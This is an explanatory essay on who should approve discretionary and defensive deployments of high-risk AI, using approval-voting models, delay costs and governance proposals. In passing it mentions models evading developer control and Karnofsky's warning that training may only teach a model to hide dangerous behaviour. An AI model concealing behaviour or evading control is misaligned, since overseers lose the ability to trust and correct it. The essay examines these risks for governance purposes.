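# Who must authorise discretionary and defensive deployments of high-risk AI

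## What is being authorised, and what makes a deployment discretionary or defensive

A high-risk deployment puts into use an AI system that could cause severe harm to people outside the organisation that uses it. Companies make most such deployments to sell a product. A few serve another purpose, such as giving a model that finds software flaws to the people who must fix them before attackers exploit them. Both kinds require someone's consent, but people disagree about whether it should come from the developer's managers, its board, a government, or those who would be harmed if things went wrong.

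*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models, sets one threshold for severe harm. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only some routes to that harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

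### Frontier models and the stages of deployment

Most of the systems in dispute are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from summarising text to writing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science for policymakers, estimates that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

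Lawmakers need a more exact test. California defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can count operations in advance, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. The capability test is a closer guide, but the public cannot see its threshold.

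"Deployment" also covers more than a product launch. It has four main stages.

1. **Internal deployment** is the use of a model inside the company that made it, including tests, before or without release. The company can switch the model off.
2. **Restricted release** gives access to selected users only, often with fewer safeguards than a public version would have. The developer can close their accounts, but it cannot make them forget what they found.
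3. **Public access** lets anyone use the model through a website or a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can still tighten filters, watch for misuse or shut the service down. By then a great many people hold its outputs, and some may have used them to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation.
4. **Publication of the weights** lets anyone download the model, copy it and alter it. The developer cannot call it back.

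Each step gives people outside the developer's control more of the model or its outputs. The last step, releasing the weights, differs in kind because it cannot be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed if it had found a hazard. Users have also retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

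A deployment that is easier to reverse can still be just as dangerous. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them execute code or launch the training of other models. Outsiders see almost none of this, and a rule that requires approval "before deployment" may not cover internal use at all. California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so legislators had to mention extensive internal use separately. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the European Union law's application to internal use as an open question.

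A company that releases a model in stages has several chances to stop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends staged release partly because developers and defenders can watch uptake at each stage. Consent to one stage should therefore not count as consent to the next.

### Optional, defensive, urgent

People tend to treat three separate questions as one. For instance, Anthropic called Project Glasswing, its 2026 release of a flaw-finding model to selected organisations, an "urgent attempt" to put the model's capabilities to defensive use. The release may well have been both urgent and defensive, but whether it was urgent is a separate question from whether it was defensive.

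A deployment is discretionary if the developer could forgo or delay it without leaving others exposed to a threat. This can depend on how long the delay would last and on whether someone else already offers the same protection.

*Is its purpose defensive?* A defensive deployment aims to prevent or reduce a harm that comes from someone or something else. (Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy, has a narrower threat in mind: dangerous AI systems from less cautious developers.)

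*Is it urgent?* An urgent deployment loses much of its value if it waits for ordinary review. Nothing in that definition requires a threat.

| Deployment | Optional? | Defensive? | Urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general commercial release that would sell as well in June as in March | Yes | No | No |
| A launch timed to beat a rival's, or to win a contract that closes on Friday | Yes | No | Yes |
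| A second flaw-finding tool for maintainers who already have an equally good one | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI system that rewrites old, insecure code in a safer programming language | For a month, more or less; for ten years, no | Yes | No |
| An AI system that finds a flaw while attackers are preparing to exploit it | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows have real counterparts, though the tools involved may not have been dangerous enough to count as high-risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes TRACTOR, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA to translate programs from the language C into Rust, which removes a whole class of memory errors. The report also states that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. A few weeks of review would make little difference to TRACTOR, because much of the C code has been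 in service for years, but would have made Big Sleep too late to stop the attempt.

Commercial urgency has its own row because a company that launches second may lose a great deal of money. Some developers have even written competitor clauses into their safety policies, which let them relax their own safety requirements because a rival has gone ahead. Such a clause is not evidence that waiting would endanger anyone outside the company.

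The developer usually decides whether a deployment counts as discretionary or defensive. If the "defensive" label brought faster approval, developers would have an incentive to claim a defensive purpose. A good purpose also doesn't make the model less capable, and a tool that finds flaws for repair also finds them for attack. Someone other than the person who wants the deployment therefore has to check the label, and that check is itself a small act of authorisation.

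### What counts as authorisation

Authorisation is consent without which a deployment may not go ahead. Companies and governments have many other arrangements that look similar, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to check whether the deployment may still go ahead after a refusal.

A company may ignore an adviser who objects, and a tester who finds a dangerous capability must rely on someone else to act on it. The US government has a small testing body of this kind, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it has a budget of $10 million a year and that the industry largely polices itself. Notification is a weaker check still. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model, and to tell the state about a critical safety incident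 within 15 days, but no state official has to approve the launch. An audit checks whether a company kept to its rules, often well after the event. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) reports that Illinois will require one every year from 2028.

The June executive order falls on the same side of the line, at least on paper. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and it disclaims any mandatory licence. But a voluntary test can become a permit in practice if no company dares to skip it. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) asked in July whether the scheme was truly voluntary. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

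A veto is one party's power to stop a deployment that others approve. Five approvers hold five vetoes if they must all agree but none if they decide by majority, so the number of vetoes can differ from the number of approvers.

### Who could be asked

Inside the company, the staff and safety officers know the model best, but the company pays their salaries. The chief executive can decide quickly but is also responsible for revenue. A board can overrule the chief executive, though it mostly sees what the executives choose to show it. Outsiders know little about how these people make decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that companies have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about internal ones, which may largely lack formal decision procedures.

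Outside the company the candidates are more varied:

- An outside evaluator could refuse as well as test, if a contract or a law gave it that power.
- A regulator could set the level of acceptable risk for everyone. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, the Federal Aviation Administration, and not the individual company, fixes the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.
- A security agency has classified intelligence about attackers that developers lack. It may also want the model for its own operations.
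- A court is independent of both company and ministry. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only at the request of the Department of Commerce. That gives the court a power to stop, with no requirement that developers seek its consent first.
- Foreign governments have hospitals and banks that run the same software as everyone else's, and usually no say in the developer's home country.
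- Affected third parties bear the harm. They are too many to ask one by one, so someone would have to speak for them, and who that is becomes a fresh dispute.

### One model, offered to everyone or to fifty maintainers

Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in widely used software and can write code to exploit them. It could open the model to the public, or offer it only to fifty vetted people who maintain open-source programs that much other software depends on. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sketches a similar case under the name "differential access", which means shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers.

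Restricting access mainly changes who can misuse the model. Public access most helps attackers who lack the money or skill to get such a tool any other way. Restricted access shuts them out unless a maintainer leaks it. The developer can also check fifty maintainers' identities, read their logs and close an account the same day. However, maintainers may need a version that refuses less, because proving that a flaw is real often requires writing an exploit. A stolen maintainer password would then be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary user's.

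Several risks are nearly the same under either plan. The weights sit on the same servers, and spies can try to steal them. The model may stray outside its instructions when a maintainer uses it, as it may with anyone else, though fewer people will be running it. A well-funded attacker can still build, steal or buy something comparable. A mistake would harm the same people, and the developer still profits, in money or reputation, from going ahead.

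What delay costs is another matter. If the public release waits three months, the developer loses revenue and users go without. If the maintainers wait three months, attackers may catch up before anyone has repaired anything. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states the condition for a useful head start: the selected defenders must have their protection in place before sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute, and before the public release. If both the repair time and the adversaries' time are random with constant rates μ and λ per year, and the public release follows after τ years, the chance of success is

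μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95, which means that adversaries need a little over a year on average. It is an assumption and nobody has measured it. Take a public release six months after the maintainers get the model, and suppose that a prior review pushes both dates back. Each period of review then multiplies the chance by the probability that adversaries are still empty-handed at the end of it:

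| Length of review before the maintainers get access | Repairs take 3 months on average | Repairs take 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 32% |
| One week | 73% | 31% |
| Three months | 58% | 25% |

On these figures, a week of review does almost no harm, a three-month review does a lot, and slow repairs do more than either. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to avoid a long queue for review, but a weak reason to skip review altogether. The calculation leaves out leaks and faulty repairs, which would lower every figure.

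It also leaves out the defenders who are not among the fifty. A small hospital's security team has no model under the restricted plan, and in Commey's baseline such defenders obtain a substitute more slowly than sophisticated adversaries do. After a year of restriction, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of holding an equivalent tool, and an excluded defender has about a 50% chance. The public release therefore has some defensive value too, so "discretionary" fits it less well than it first seemed to. Commey does not conclude that developers should release, because new opportunists and the impossibility of recalling published weights can outweigh the gain.

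An approver can use two methods to keep control without creating a queue. A standing authorisation permits a defined class of urgent actions in advance, such as giving access to maintainers who have already passed a background check. With after-the-fact review, the action begins first and the approver decides soon afterwards whether it may continue. This second method depends on being able to stop the action, so it suits access for fifty accounts, works less well for a public service, and is useless once the model's weights are on the internet.

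Deploying to the fifty maintainers creates fewer opportunities for misuse than deploying to the public, and the maintainers have less time to spare. But the developer is no more neutral a judge of its own plans. Should a defensive purpose change who approves a deployment, how many approvers there are, or only the timing of their review?

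## Formal models of approval: errors, delay and the number of vetoes

Since the 1980s, economists have studied a simplified version of this problem, asking how many fallible people should have to agree before an organisation goes ahead. An approver can err by clearing a dangerous deployment or by refusing a safe one. With a fixed number of reviewers, requiring more of them to agree means that fewer dangerous deployments are cleared but more safe ones are refused.

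### Counting approvals

Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations that differ in how many members must approve a project. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) covered the two extremes: a hierarchy, where every level must approve, and a "polyarchy", where any one unit can accept the project alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added committees that require a set number of votes.

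Suppose that each of n reviewers approves a project with probability p, independently of the others. If all must agree, the project passes with probability p^n. If any one of them suffices, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If at least k of the n must approve, the probability is

the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. A competent reviewer has a high p for safe projects and a low p for dangerous ones.

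In an example with illustrative numbers, three reviewers each clear a safe deployment 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. Of the deployments they see, 80% are safe. A safe deployment brings a benefit of 10 if it is a discretionary launch or 300 if it is a badly needed defence, and a dangerous one does harm worth 500. The expected value of an approval rule is 0.8 × benefit × its chance of clearing a safe deployment, minus 0.2 × 500 × its chance of clearing a dangerous one.

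| Rule | Clears a safe deployment | Clears a dangerous one | Value if the benefit is 10 | Value if the benefit is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 72.9% | 0.8% | +5.0 | +174.2 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | −2.6 | +222.9 |
| Any one | 99.9% | 48.8% | −40.8 | +191.0 |

Unanimity is the best rule for the discretionary launch, and a majority is best for the defensive one. The two rules give different results only when two reviewers approve and one refuses. The deployment then still has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, which means an expected loss of 45. That loss outweighs the discretionary launch's benefit of 10 but is far smaller than the defensive launch's benefit of 300. Majority approval becomes better than unanimity at a benefit of about 49, and letting any single reviewer approve becomes the best rule only above about 1,780.

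This calculation does not depend on whether a deployment is defensive. A defensive deployment with a small benefit, such as a second flaw-finding tool for maintainers who already have a good one, belongs under the unanimity rule, along with commercial launches. A launch with no defensive purpose could qualify for majority approval if its benefit to everyone, rather than the developer's revenue, were large enough. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but too dangerous for society to gain from the deployment. The same numbers produce this situation if the developer collects the whole benefit of 10 but would bear only 5% of the harm. The developer then expects to gain 3 by launching without review, while society as a whole expects to lose 92.

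The switching point deserves little weight because it depends heavily on the assumed harm and the share of deployments that are safe. If the harm is 5,000 instead of 500, unanimity wins even when the benefit is 300. If 95% of deployments are safe instead of 80%, the switch comes at a benefit of about 10 instead of 49. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and recommends that they inform release decisions without determining them. It also warns that a fixed limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A fixed limit on benefit would give them a similar reason to overestimate benefits.

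Adding reviewers without giving each one a veto reduces the dependence on those estimates. Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. With five reviewers of the same quality, a rule of four out of five approves 91.9% of safe deployments and 0.7% of dangerous ones, so it beats unanimity among three on both counts. It is worth 6.7 at a benefit of 10. At a benefit of 300, the defensive case, it is worth 219.8, which is close to the best that three reviewers can do. Unanimity among all five would stop 41% of safe deployments, so adding reviewers can do real damage if each one gets a veto.

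Reviewers cost money, and Sah and Stiglitz point out that error-free decisions would need an unlimited number of them. They also assume that each reviewer's error rates are fixed. In practice, a reviewer who knows that her vote matters only when everyone else has approved may decide that the others are probably right and sign despite her doubts. In the defensive example she would be correct to do so, because two approvals and one refusal still favour going ahead. As a result, a unanimity rule can appear strict even though nobody uses the veto.

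### When anyone can act, and when anyone can block

An approval process inside one company has little effect if nine other companies can release something similar. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, even if the others disagree. They assume that all the members want what is best for everyone and that their errors in judgment are random and independent. Even so, the group acts too often, because the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

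The formula is the same as for the any-one rule. If ten developers could each publish a harmful model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Nobody in this story is greedy or careless. Bostrom and colleagues also give a version in which each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error. If the true value lies one standard deviation below zero, four actors are enough to make the mistake about as likely as not. (A competitor clause would make matters worse, since one company's error could then loosen its rivals' safety requirements.)

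They propose three kinds of remedy:

- The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This takes time, and they may still disagree afterwards. Sometimes the information is itself the dangerous thing, as it would be for a method of attacking software.
- Each actor can correct for the curse alone, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one worked case, where the true values and the errors have the same spread, an actor with one possible rival should go ahead only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations. With three possible rivals the bar rises to 1.
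- The actors can keep their private opinions but leave the decision to someone else, such as an existing institution or a majority vote. In a simulation with five actors, majority voting came close to the result that perfect knowledge would give.

The vote raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a poll of those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but chose not to because they thought the project harmful. In AI, a vote among companies with a flaw-finding model would leave out any company that had decided against building one. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a case in which two of the three actors able to carry out an initiative favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally preferable.

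The main objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that it is far from clear that past societies would have done better by restraining their mavericks, which Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made unilateral action rarer than it should have been in the past. Neither side has counted the cases. But the objection is weakest where a single mistake is large and permanent. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas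 of farmland. Publishing model weights is more like that release than like most acts of dissent, because it is also hard to reverse.

Vetoes can also block a defence that people need. If ten parties must all consent to it and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and they cite the UN Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can stop a resolution. Some of those vetoes reflect national interest rather than honest error, so a panel of governments could well block more than the formula predicts.

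If six of the ten had to approve, each type of mistake would occur in fewer than one in ten thousand cases, provided that the errors are independent. The rule would also need a way to bind the four who lost, and a vote among developers would have little effect on someone who had stolen the model. Guest and colleagues recommend licences that let a regulator block a deployment, and stronger protection for model weights so that fewer actors can deploy on their own.

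### What a review costs in time

Requiring more approvers doesn't have to take longer. In Sah and Stiglitz's committees, members examine a project at the same time, while in their hierarchies each level waits for the one below. A hierarchy saves work because a project rejected early never reaches the top. With the reviewers from the example, a dangerous deployment needs 1.2 evaluations on average instead of three. But a hierarchy is also the slowest arrangement for anything that passes, which matters when the benefit has a deadline.

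Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a deadline as a fixed date when a superior substitute arrives and a project, which has yielded the same benefit every day, stops yielding any. Suppose that a defensive model protects its users equally well each day for 90 days, until attackers catch up. A review that lasts d days then leaves a fraction 1 − d/90 of the total benefit. A 30-day review, the longest that the US framework of June 2026 allows for, forgoes a third of it. If the daily benefit instead fell linearly to zero over the 90 days, the same review would forgo 56%, so the loss depends on how the benefit declines as well as on how long it lasts.

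To find out when a review is still worth having, let a be the chance that the deployment is safe, B its full benefit and H the harm if it is dangerous. Let s and r be the chances that the review clears a safe deployment and a dangerous one. Launching at once is worth aB − (1 − a)H. Reviewing first is worth aBs(1 − d/90) − (1 − a)Hr. The review is therefore the better choice when

(1 − a) × H × (1 − r) > a × B × [1 − s × (1 − d/90)].

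The left side is the harm the review prevents, and the right side is the benefit people lose through delay and mistaken refusals.

For the defensive deployment with a benefit of 300, review under a two-out-of-three rule has the same average value as no review when it takes about 32 days. A 30-day review is barely better than none (145 against 140), while a one-week review is much better (205). For the launch with a benefit of 10, going ahead without review loses 92 on average, so no amount of delay could justify skipping review.

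The number of vetoes and the order of the reviews interact with the deadline. Here is the same defensive deployment, with each reviewer taking a week:

| Arrangement | Days before release | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 140 |
| One reviewer | 7 | 179 |
| Three at the same time, two must approve | 7 | 205 |
| Three at the same time, all must approve | 7 | 161 |
| Three in turn, all must approve | 21 | 133 |

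Three reviewers who act in sequence, each with a veto, produce a worse result than no review. The same three produce the best result in the table when they work in parallel and decide by majority. On these numbers, when a defensive deployment is urgent, it is better to reorganise the reviewers in this way than to keep only one of them.

Reviewing a release after it has started is another way to avoid the delay. Aghion and Tirole, who call this "contingent delegation", add that stopping a project is expensive, so the superior intervenes only when the expected loss is large and lets smaller mistakes continue. Suppose the three reviewers spend the same week, but the release goes ahead on the first day. Leaving aside the cost of stopping, this is better than prior review only if less than about 21% of the harm would occur before the stop took effect. A release to fifty accounts that the developer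 can close within an hour would probably meet that condition.

### Three signatures on one test report

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that reviewers are independent, which is hard to defend in AI. A safety officer, a board member and a government official may all read the same test results, written by the developer's staff, so misleading results would mislead all three.

If the three reviewers always reach the same verdict because they rely on the same evidence, requiring unanimity is no better than asking one reviewer. The chance of clearing a dangerous deployment rises from 0.8% with independent reviewers to 20%, and the discretionary launch with a benefit of 10 goes from an expected gain of 5 to an expected loss of 12.8. If the reviewers share a verdict in only one case out of ten and judge independently in the rest, the panel clears 2.7% of dangerous deployments, more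 than three times the share it clears when they are fully independent.

One approver with her own evidence is a better safeguard than several extra approvers who rely on someone else's. If two of the reviewers share the developer's report but the third runs her own tests on the model, requiring unanimity lets through 4% of dangerous deployments, and the launch is again worth 2.5.

Aghion and Tirole explain why shared evidence also shifts power. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior knows the facts, she chooses her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows them, she approves whatever he proposes, which is worth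 αB to her on average, where α measures how closely his interests match hers. Before the cost of her investigation, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

If the developer always knows its own model and the official learns the facts one time in five, the developer in effect makes four decisions out of five. The official can still refuse but rarely does, because without the facts she has no grounds for preferring anything else.

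Urgency strengthens the effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior facing a deadline investigates for less time the sooner the benefit expires, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without investigating. Overwork has a similar effect. A government office with a hundred urgent applications and two engineers would have formal authority over every application but real authority over very few. Giving such an office a legal veto is therefore not enough, and the budget for its own testing may matter more than the wording of its powers.

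A business model of this kind applies only partly to catastrophes. The superior in the model approves proposals she doesn't understand because the worst a poor one can lead to is a missed opportunity. An official who could be approving a disaster may refuse everything she doesn't understand, which brings back the problem of blocked defensive deployments. Aghion and Tirole address this case briefly in a footnote. If some proposals would do real damage, and the subordinate has evidence that the superior can verify, she can withhold approval until he rules out the damaging ones. An approver of high-risk AI could do the same by accepting only test results that her staff can reproduce.

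Two more of their results tell against piling on approvers. A subordinate whose interests differ sharply from his superior's may withhold what he knows, for fear that a well-informed superior will overrule him. A developer facing a strict regulator could have the same motive, so a veto probably needs a duty of disclosure alongside it. And when several superiors share the benefits of good oversight, each has less reason to do the checking herself. Five approvers may each assume that one of the other four has read the appendix. (The effect can go the other way if investigating gets steeply harder for any one person, because many light readers then learn more than one exhausted one.)

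### Calling a launch defensive

If defensive deployments get a faster track, the temptation to mislabel a commercial launch depends on three quantities. Let G be what the developer gains from the faster track, q the chance that an auditor checks the claim and exposes it, and F the penalty. A developer that cares only about money will mislabel the launch whenever

G > q × F.

If a launch earns $1 million a day, and ordinary review takes 30 days while defensive review takes two, falsely labelling the launch defensive is worth $28 million. If one false claim in ten is caught, the penalty must exceed $280 million to deter false claims. If half are caught, it need only exceed $56 million. These figures are also illustrative, but in general rarer audits require larger penalties, and a small company may be unable to pay $280 million. Large penalties also frighten honest applicants when the definition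 of "defensive" is vague, because an auditor might disagree with them in good faith.

Regulators can also reduce G. If ordinary review took 10 days instead of 30, the false label would be worth only $8 million, and the necessary penalty at the same audit rate would fall to $80 million. Better still, regulators could limit the fast track to what a defence requires, such as access for named maintainers, with no right to sell the model to anyone else. A developer that used a false label to get onto that track would gain fifty users but still have to wait for its commercial launch.

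## Proposals for who should consent, and the arguments behind them

Sah and Stiglitz's mathematics applies equally to reviewers who are managers, officials or foreign governments, so it does not determine which of them to ask. Proposals for choosing among them usually start from either who knows enough to judge the danger or who will suffer if the judgment is wrong. The first concern tends to favour developers and expert regulators, while the second favours a much larger group.

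### The developer

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky described the developer's choice as the "deployment problem". A company about to build extremely powerful AI might cause a catastrophe if it deploys in haste, but if it waits too long, a less careful company might cause one instead. Karnofsky advises deploying only when a catastrophe is unlikely, but then doing so urgently, because safe systems could help to contain dangerous ones. They could find and patch security holes, or help governments watch for reckless projects. A rogue AI would also find it harder to make money or gain allies if equally capable safe systems were already at work.

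On this view urgency affects how fast the developer moves once its system has passed the safety bar, and the bar itself stays put. But in a footnote Karnofsky gives a different test, which he says applies in theory: deploy if the risks of not deploying are greater than the risks of deploying. Let p be the chance that the developer's own system causes a catastrophe. Let r be the chance that someone else's system does so if the developer holds back, and r′ the chance if it deploys. Deployment then lowers the total risk when

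p + (1 − p) × r′ < r, or equivalently p < (r − r′) / (1 − r′).

With illustrative values of 10% for r and 6% for r′, the developer should deploy if p is below about 4.3%. A developer that estimates p at 3% will deploy, believing this cuts the total risk to 8.8%. If p is actually 8%, deploying raises the total to 13.5%. If r and r′ both double, the limit on p rises to about 9%, so a company that considers its rivals more dangerous may accept more danger from its own product. A competitor clause works in much the same way.

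All three numbers come from a company that wants to deploy. Karnofsky warns that developers will easily persuade themselves that their systems are safer than other people's, and that those with the final say may be thinking mainly of their shareholders. He also warns that training dangerous behaviour out of a model may only teach it to hide that behaviour. A product could therefore seem safe enough to sell long before it was trustworthy.

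Part of his remedy is for companies to appoint executives and directors who can make decisions that lose money. He also hopes that governments will monitor dangerous projects everywhere, and so comes close to admitting that developers should not decide alone. Developers' knowledge and speed are good reasons to give them a veto over their own deployments, but weaker reasons to treat their approval as sufficient.

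### A regulator

Licensing would move the final decision to a government. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of this proposal. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and, like a bank or an airline, would have to meet safety standards to keep it. The group thought a licence to develop such a model might also be necessary, because a model can leak before its launch. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them online within a week.

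They also suggested fixed rules that would link the assessed risk of a model to the way its developer may deploy it:

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Deploy with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Deploy, but keep the weights from risky recipients and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
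| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Deploy with safeguards such as identity checks and bans on certain uses |
| Severe risk that nobody can reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it undeployed, guard it from theft and consider deleting it |

A defensive deployment would face the same regulator as any other. Its purpose could still change the result, because the third row allows a developer to deploy a model for beneficial uses only. A regulator might let a developer release a flaw-finding model to maintainers but not to the public. Anderljung and colleagues measure a model's danger against what people could already do without it. That is sensible for any single release, but each release a regulator permits adds to what people can already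 do, so the next one looks less dangerous.

In 2023 the group thought licensing was excessive for the models that existed then. It worried that premature rules would soon be outdated, that under-qualified officials would end up serving the industry, and that the cost of compliance would protect large companies from smaller competitors.

Three years later, Sexton (2026) argued in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the United States should wait no longer to make vetting mandatory for the most powerful models. Under his proposal, a model that failed could not be released to the public. Either the government's small testing body, which he calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or a group of private verifiers, licensed by the government and paid by the developers, could do the vetting.

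Much of Sexton's argument is about arbitrary power. The White House can already stop a release through executive orders and export controls, as it did with an Anthropic model in June 2026, and it does not have to treat similar models alike or explain its decisions. A legal process would at least tie the decision to evidence. This is a response to people who oppose vetting because they fear a government veto, since on his account the government already has one.

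Sexton acknowledges that federal agencies can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months. He points to a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia used for years before US regulators approved it. He also warns that a future administration could use a formal power over releases to punish companies it dislikes. Private verifiers might be harder for politicians to pressure, but they could become rubber stamps for the developers who pay them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a launch whether to block it.

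To limit delay, Sexton would make every decision temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. He would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to a new model. He does not say whether they would get it before vetting was complete, and the scheme's value in an emergency depends on that. A time limit also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers miss it. Silence could reasonably count as approval for fifty accounts that the developer can close, but it should count as refusal for published weights. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, up from the $15 million he says it has now. Without more money, it could routinely miss its deadlines.

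### Authority divided by question

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) divides a deployment into two decisions, whereas licensing treats it as one. It argues that the provider, which makes the model, should decide whether a dangerous capability becomes available at all, because it sees the evidence first. The organisation that uses the model should decide whether a particular action goes ahead, because it knows the local facts and has to answer for the result. If both kinds of risk are serious, the provider and the organisation must both agree. Wang writes only that the provider "may deserve" an emergency veto over catastrophic deployments, and denies that this would entitle it to run its customers' ordinary approvals.

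For example, if a hospital wanted to use a flaw-finding model, the developer would decide whether to grant access, and the hospital would decide whether the model could change a live server's settings on a given night. The hospital's engineers would know that the server supports the intensive care unit, while the developer would see only another command.

Wang proposes no special rule for defensive uses but discusses urgency. During an incident, staff may ask an AI agent to grant someone temporary access to a protected system. Such exceptions seem normal under pressure but can be hard to undo. An organisation should therefore decide in advance who may grant an exception and when it expires, which is a small-scale standing authorisation.

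Organisations vary in competence, and they cannot see all the hidden abilities of the models they use. Wang replies that providers should set minimum safeguards and disclose more of what they know. That may be enough when a bank lets an agent handle its own files, but it is less convincing for high-risk deployments, where the harm reaches people outside the organisation. Wang wants authority to rest with whoever bears the consequences, and cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. But strangers also bear the consequences of a cyberattack, so the same principle should give them some authority too. Wang acknowledges a possible bias, because the approach the paper favours closely resembles Wang's own earlier design for approving and recording AI actions.

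Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, separates safety decisions from strategic ones. She imagines that the US government has taken control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether it should. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's consent at several points, including before training a large model, using it internally, and connecting it to new systems or data.

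At each point the staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. If they could not make one, the project would stop. Decisions that might be irreversible would need a supermajority of the board, and minor ones a simple majority. She expects pauses would probably be necessary, because nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model by the time someone can train it.

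Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run immediately, and the President could also order a halt. Keeping a staff member's halt in force would require approval from progressively more senior people, with the board deciding last. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. A saboteur could also halt a run, so she suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

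The board would judge only technical safety. It would have no say in how the government used AI against its adversaries, because she doesn't want a few experts to have that much power. In a footnote she concedes that the two subjects can't be clearly separated, since fear of a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts.

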